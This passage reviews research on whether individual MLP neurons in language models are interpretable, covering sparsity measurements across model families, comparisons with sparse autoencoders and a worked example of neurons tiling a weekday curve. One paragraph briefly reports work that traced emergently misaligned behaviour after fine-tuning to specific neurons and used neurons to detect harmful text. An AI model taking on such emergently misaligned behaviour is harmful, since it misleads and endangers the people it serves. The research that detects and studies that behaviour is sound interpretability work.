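Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, test this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions, which another model then used in three tests:

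- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy alternative, so the 95% isn't very informative. The repair test is much harder to pass with a vague description. But both the simulation and the overall argument concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

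### How sparse are the neurons?

Focusing on strong activations is justified only if the weak ones don't matter. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this left one part of each layer untouched: a shared expert that processes every token. If one counts its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough for the same rise in loss. The claim of sparsity therefore survives for this model in a weaker form.

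The same test on 23 open models gave less clear-cut results. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
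| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. For the same model family, Google recommends autoencoders with 30 to 60 active latents per layer. The two figures don't correspond to the same accuracy, but the gap is large enough to show why people wanted dictionaries. Even if every neuron has a clear description, someone explaining one prediction must still work through thousands of descriptions per layer, unless most have little to do with the question.

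Other researchers reject the broader conclusions. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters writes that interpretability is supposed to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations. A description of a neuron that predicts well on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

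### Neurons in use

Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, have since found some support for using neurons to interpret models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same both times. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those represented related concepts.

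Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Latents also fell roughly between the two. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning in models with emergent misalignment, and found neurons behind the trained behaviour. The GPT-4o study did not include a simpler method of this kind, which needs no dictionary. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

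Autoencoders would still be useful if neurons were readable, because most dictionaries describe the residual stream, which has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLPs. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons and a featurizer would still be necessary for the stream.

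### A curve made of neurons

Neurons can represent a curve, but only by tiling it, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the activation x:

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(t) = t·σ(t).

The neuron then scales its fixed output vector by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose g and u both point at Wednesday on the weekday circle and have length 5. The neuron's activation, relative to its value on Wednesday, is 0.37 on Tuesday and Thursday and about 0.01 on the other four days. The plain dot product was 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, so the multiplication makes the neuron more selective. But the neuron can only write along one line, so covering the whole week takes several neurons with different output vectors.

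One advantage of this tiling over an autoencoder's is that the neurons are part of the model, so two researchers studying the same model find the same ones, while an autoencoder can learn different atoms each time it is trained. But someone still has to work out which neurons belong together, which a block-sparse featurizer would do during training.

Some curves also come from attention heads rather than neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads produce the curve that represents the character count, so a catalogue of MLP neurons could include the neurons that read this curve but not the heads that produce it.
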